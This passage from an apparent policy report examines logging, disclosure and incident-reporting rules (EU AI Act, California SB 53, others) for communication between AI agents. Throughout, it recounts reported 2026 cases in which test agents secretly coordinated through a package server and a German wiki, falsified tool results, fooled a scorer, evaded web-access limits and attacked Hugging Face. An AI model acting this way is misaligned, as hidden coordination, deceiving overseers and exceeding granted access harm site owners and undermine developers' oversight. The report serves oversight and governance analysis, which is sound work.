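If someone deletes or edits entry 50, the fingerprints from entry 50 onwards no longer match. The operator could secretly recompute them, so it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else. In the purchase, each side could include its latest fingerprint in every message it signs. The restaurant would then have proof of what the wholesaler's log contained at that moment, without having seen the log.

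A chained log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it would have exposed the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified only if software outside the agents' reach had written the entries first.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about their agents, whatever they record privately. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. For many business products, public information did not show whether an operator could monitor individual runs.

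A company may keep logs that it does not document, and it may show its customers more than it publishes. But a website owner who finds strange edits, as happened on DSEWiki, is not a customer and can see only what the developer publishes.

### Private data in the logs

A complete log of agents' messages contains a lot of information about people who never agreed to be recorded. The restaurant's order might include the name and phone number of the cook who takes the delivery. Logs from Hylak's example of an agent that acts as a therapist would be much more sensitive. The A2A specification bars personal data from logs unless it is required and properly protected. It also recommends limiting how long data is kept and giving users a way to have their data deleted.

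Protecting users' privacy conflicts with oversight. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) praises activity logs as a way to trace harmful behaviour, but its measures for protecting privacy include not recording a model's inputs and outputs and turning off the classifiers that audit them. An operator that adopted these measures would lose most of the benefit of activity logs.

Selective disclosure gives up less. The operator's software splits an entry into fields and stores a fingerprint of each. For a field $x$ it adds a long random number $r$:

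$c = H(x, r)$

The chained log contains only the fingerprints $c$, and the operator keeps $x$ and $r$ elsewhere. To show an investigator the number of plates, the operator hands over that field and its random number, and the investigator checks them against the fingerprint. The cook's phone number stays hidden. Without the random number, a computer could find the phone number by trying every possible one. If the cook asks for deletion, the operator deletes $x$ and $r$, and investigators can still verify the rest of the chain. But somebody has to decide in advance which fields matter, and a suspicious message between agents may look like an ordinary line of free text.

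Operators can also delete logs after a fixed time. The length of that time matters because outsiders often find problems late. The findings about DSEWiki appeared 74 days after the agents' main activity there ended, so deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of messages early unless an alert comes in, and to keep times, IDs and fingerprints for longer. Investigators would then still know which agents had been in contact, though sometimes not what they wrote.

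The privacy objection is weakest for training and test runs, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. OpenAI's agents on the package server were being trained or tested, so there were no customer conversations to protect. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes that researchers have used test tasks to study agents without reading real users' logs. Developers have little excuse for not keeping and reading full records of training and test runs, even if a therapy agent's logs deserve much stricter limits.

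### Central records and small operators

If every operator sent its logs to one place, they would be easy to join, but one security flaw like Moltbook's could expose them all. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that collecting such data could also concentrate power. Whoever held the record of millions of purchases would know the sellers' prices and the buyers' habits.

Alternatively, each operator could keep its own log, share only fingerprints of it, and disclose the relevant entries after an incident. This is safer, but it relies on operators cooperating when they may be at fault. The fingerprints would at least show whether an operator had changed its log or was refusing to produce one that had existed.

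Small operators would find this harder than large ones because someone has to manage keys, answer deletion requests, follow changes in the protocol and read the alerts. Eon, which has an engineering team, had to write its own extension so that a second person could check where an answer came from. Storage costs very little, since a business whose agents handle a thousand tasks a day, with 20 messages of two kilobytes each, produces only about 15 gigabytes a year. *Governing AI Agents* argues that people are unlikely to trust agents with important jobs unless the agents' activity is visible, so operators have some commercial reason to pay for logging. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already host A2A agents and could do the logging for their small customers, but they would then hold something close to the central record that critics fear.

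### Agents that use another channel

None of these proposals would record messages that agents leave outside the channels they cover, so an A2A log would have been empty for the weeks when OpenAI's agents improvised their message boards.

Identifiers could still help if they cover everything an agent sends to the outside world. If OpenAI's network had added one to all its agents' web traffic, the administrator of DSEWiki could have known in May whom to contact. The operator's network has to add the identifier, because an agent that attaches its own can also leave it out. Operators have a reason not to add one, since websites may block visitors that identify themselves as agents, and the *2025 AI Agent Index* found products designed to get past such blocks. Goodwill alone probably won't get operators to meet the Wikimedia Foundation's request that agents be easy to identify.

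Inside a company there is no such conflict, and the simplest measure, giving each run its own login for the package server instead of a shared one, would have taken OpenAI little effort. The server's ordinary log would then have shown when one supposedly isolated agent opened a file that another had written. A program could have raised an alert at the first such file in May without reading what the agents wrote.

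## Laws and official rules on logs, disclosure and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on what companies must record and report about their AI systems, but it would have required few of the records that investigators used in the cases of 2026. Its logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether that duty covers models still in testing.

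### Logs under the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A person who runs an assistant for purely private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people notice when a system has become risky or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Providers of other systems must decide which events are relevant. A log showing that one agent contacted another at 14:05,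 but not what the message said, might be enough.

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs if they give reasons for the request, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These articles give no such right to researchers or to the owner of a website that an agent has damaged.

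Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the wiki case, but not for the earliest clear traces Cable and colleagues found of agents getting around limits on their web access. Those traces dated from 6 March, so an operator could have deleted that day's logs on 6 September, 17 days before the findings appeared.

The EU postponed the logging rules through the digital omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). High-risk systems already on sale when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, the kind that run most agents, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act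 Amendments Enter into Force*.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording events automatically (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates | At least six months |
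| Informing people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction |
| Marking AI-generated text (Article 50) | Providers of systems that generate it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | None stated |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
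| Reporting serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |

### Disclosure to people

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design their AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require an agent to identify itself to another agent.

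The rule on marking could affect agents' messages more. Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. If the text had carried such marks and they had survived posting, they could have helped researchers separate AI text from human text on Moltbook, and the administrator of DSEWiki could have confirmed that the strange edits came from an AI. Such a mark does not identify the agent or its operator, so the administrator still would not have known whom to contact.

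### What counts as a serious incident

The Act has two duties to report incidents. The more precise one, in Article 73, covers only high-risk systems. This duty has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It therefore probably has little effect before December 2027.

Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters an AI system in a way that could affect an investigation. In July OpenAI switched its package server to a fresh installation, which removed the agents' message board. Even if Article 73 had applied, it might not have prohibited this, because the server was not the AI system.

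Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, but the article sets no deadline in days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports did not fill this gap because it dealt only with Article 73. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

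Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face may qualify as serious harm to property. The wiki case is less likely to qualify, because the agents mainly took up an administrator's time. The first message board on OpenAI's package server probably would not qualify, because agents can exchange notes for weeks without harming anyone outside the company. A reporting duty that depends on harm therefore tends not to apply when a warning would be most useful.

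In the wiki case, OpenAI seems to have known about the agents by 21 June. If the wiki had counted as a serious incident that had to be reported within 15 days, the report would have been due on 6 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Regulators could hardly have stopped the attack in that time, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing shortly before the company restarted its test.

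### Does the Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI's best defence is probably Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The research model behind most of the attack was still internal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents, would need a separate legal assessment because the exemption depends on whether a model was already on the market.

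One argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover testing "in real world conditions". This may apply to the agents on DSEWiki, because OpenAI had deliberately given them access to the live web. It applies less easily to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The Hugging Face attack could therefore be easier to exempt, even though it was more harmful. The argument is also uncertain for the wiki, since the Act's rules on real-world testing mainly concern planned trials.

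Another argument relies on Article 55 itself, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would have little effect if everything before a sale were exempt. A developer could reply that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, and then also covers how the company built it.

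The third argument concerns internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use requires that the use be "in the Union", so where OpenAI ran its tests could matter.

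### The EU's response to the incidents

The Commission first commented on the wiki on 7 September, three days after the researchers published their findings. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had received an incident report and was looking into the case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the report came from OpenAI. Neither article gives the report's date, so they do not show whether OpenAI reported the wiki before outsiders found it.

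Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests the Act may not have required the report. The commentary comes from a consultancy that sells advice on the Act, but the doubt is reasonable, given the research exemption and the definition of a serious incident. If Hennis is right, OpenAI told the EU about the case voluntarily.

In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". They concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions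 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October.

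The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Reports of the October requests do not mention DSEWiki, although this German site may be the affair's clearest connection to Europe.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply and after both OpenAI incidents. A developer that breaks the rules or gives the Commission misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

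For the AI systems that the Office supervises, the omnibus added powers to inspect business premises and to order companies to keep data. Such an order could stop a company from deleting transcripts during an inquiry, but it cannot supply a log that the company never made or has already deleted.

### California and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state keeps the individual reports confidential, and a violation can cost a developer up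 to $1 million.

Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another kind, closer to the OpenAI cases, is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer and falsified some tool results in a test designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that this test was not designed to provoke deception, but the higher risk of catastrophe is harder to establish. SB 53 does not require developers to keep transcripts or log what agents write to one another.

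The main new federal measure on AI companies' internal safety is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

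How useful the auditors are will depend on what they can see. OpenAI chose the transcripts and the dates for METR's investigation. The minimum standards could specify in advance which records an auditor may examine and require companies to log every place where their test agents can write. Whether the standards will do either is still undecided.

### Do any of these rules mention agents talking to each other?

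The AI Act comes close to addressing communication between AI agents, because its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from a system's interaction with "other AI systems". Providers of high-risk systems will have to consider such misuse when they assess risks. The EU's code of practice is more direct, listing collusion and conflict with other AI models among the tendencies that developers should take into account.

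In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It describes systems of several agents and the protocols that connect them. It recommends, but does not require, that companies limit what agents can access, make particular people accountable for them, and test and monitor them.

China's Cybersecurity Law was not written for AI agents, but its record-keeping duty is broader than the AI Act's. Network operators must keep network logs for at least six months, whether people or programs use the network. This rule would apply to a Chinese version of Moltbook. Network logs can show that two accounts were in contact, but they need not contain the messages.

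### Two private assistants on an open platform

Suppose Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant arrange a holiday flat swap on a platform like Moltbook. Ana and Ben both live in the EU and use their assistants only for private matters.

The AI Act does not require either owner to keep records. The assistants are not high-risk, so their providers do not have to keep logs either, even after December 2027. If the assistants run on open-source software such as OpenClaw, most of the Act does not apply to that software, though Article 50 still does. The company that supplies the underlying model has to document the model, but not each conversation. The Act's logging articles impose no duty on a site that only carries the messages.

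The platform may keep the messages for its own reasons, but EU data protection law limits what it can do with them. Ana can ask the platform for the personal data it holds about her, but the AI Act does not entitle her to Ben's transcript. Nobody has to tell her that the two assistants have been in contact. If Ben himself writes to Ana's assistant, the provider must have designed it to tell him that he is dealing with an AI.

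Different rules apply if Ana is a recruiter whose agent screens applicants. That use is high-risk, so from December 2027 she and the provider will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. She will also have to tell applicants that she uses the system, and report any serious incident to the provider and the authorities. But her logs will cover only her own agent. If an applicant's private assistant persuades her agent to change a ranking, there may be no log of the assistant's side of the exchange.

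### A laboratory's test agents on a stranger's website

Suppose a developer outside the EU tests unreleased agents on the web, and the agents start leaving messages for each other on a German hobby site. If the research exemption applies, the AI Act does not require the developer to keep transcripts, inform the AI Office or contact the site's owner.

If the exemption does not apply and the model has systemic risk, the developer must document how it tests the model. Its EU representative must keep this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. The documentation need not include the messages, and the Act sets no period for keeping them. If the case counts as a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office.

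Even then, neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires the developer to tell the site's owner. The owner may have a clearer duty to report than the developer, because EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach that puts people at risk. A small site's owner could therefore have to report what the agents took without knowing who sent them.

In California, a large developer would have 15 days to inform the Office of Emergency Services if the case met the definition of a critical safety incident. Messages on a wiki alone probably would not meet it. The wiki's owner would again not be informed.

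### What an automatic register gets wrong

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor draws on news articles, which it summarises using AI, so it can include cases that no company has reported. At least three of its entries cover DSEWiki, and each entry has a different problem.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the events to spring 2024, two years too early. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates their start to May 2023, three years too early. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date, combines the events on the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face, and describes the wiki, a nearly abandoned hobby site, as "critical online infrastructure".

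Counting the entries would give three incidents when there was only one, or two if Hugging Face is included. Someone who relied on the dates might conclude that OpenAI's agents had been taking over websites since 2023. The monitor labels the summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as official OECD views. But the word "critical" could mislead even a careful reader, because disruption of critical infrastructure is one of the harms that make an incident serious under EU law.

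Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the EU wants its incident reporting to align with international efforts such as this monitor. Shared categories would help researchers compare cases. To avoid these errors, though, the register would need a first-hand report of each incident, with dates and an identifying number that later articles could cite. It would also need reports of cases that never reached the news.

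### Should the law require logs of messages between agents?

The best argument for a specific duty to keep agents' messages is that current rules largely let companies decide what to log. A provider could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show what its agent wrote to another company's agent. Regulators would also find it easier to check whether a company had kept the messages than to prove, after an incident, that the harm was serious enough to report.

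Opponents can point out that such a duty would have changed little at OpenAI, which had the messages and still let the test continue. It also would not expose agents that collude without sending messages, and it would force even small operators to accept the privacy risks and costs of logging, which they can now choose to avoid.

A message is also hard to define. A law that covered only channels built for communication would miss improvised ones such as OpenAI's package server, but covering every file that another agent might read would include nearly everything an agent does.

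A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require developers of the most powerful models to keep complete transcripts of training and test runs, and a record of every outside site their agents wrote to. Investigators could then search for messages without anyone having to define them in advance. The privacy objection is also weakest for training and test runs. A year would be a safer minimum retention period than six months, because outsiders found the traces from March so late.

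Logs alone would not have helped the administrator of DSEWiki, who needed to know whose agents were editing the site. The law could also require a developer to contact a site's owner within days of discovering that its agents had written there without permission, even if they had caused no serious harm. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations, so the task is manageable for a company of its size. Developers may object that they would have to send many trivial notices, but they would have fewer to send if fewer of their agents wrote on strangers' websites.
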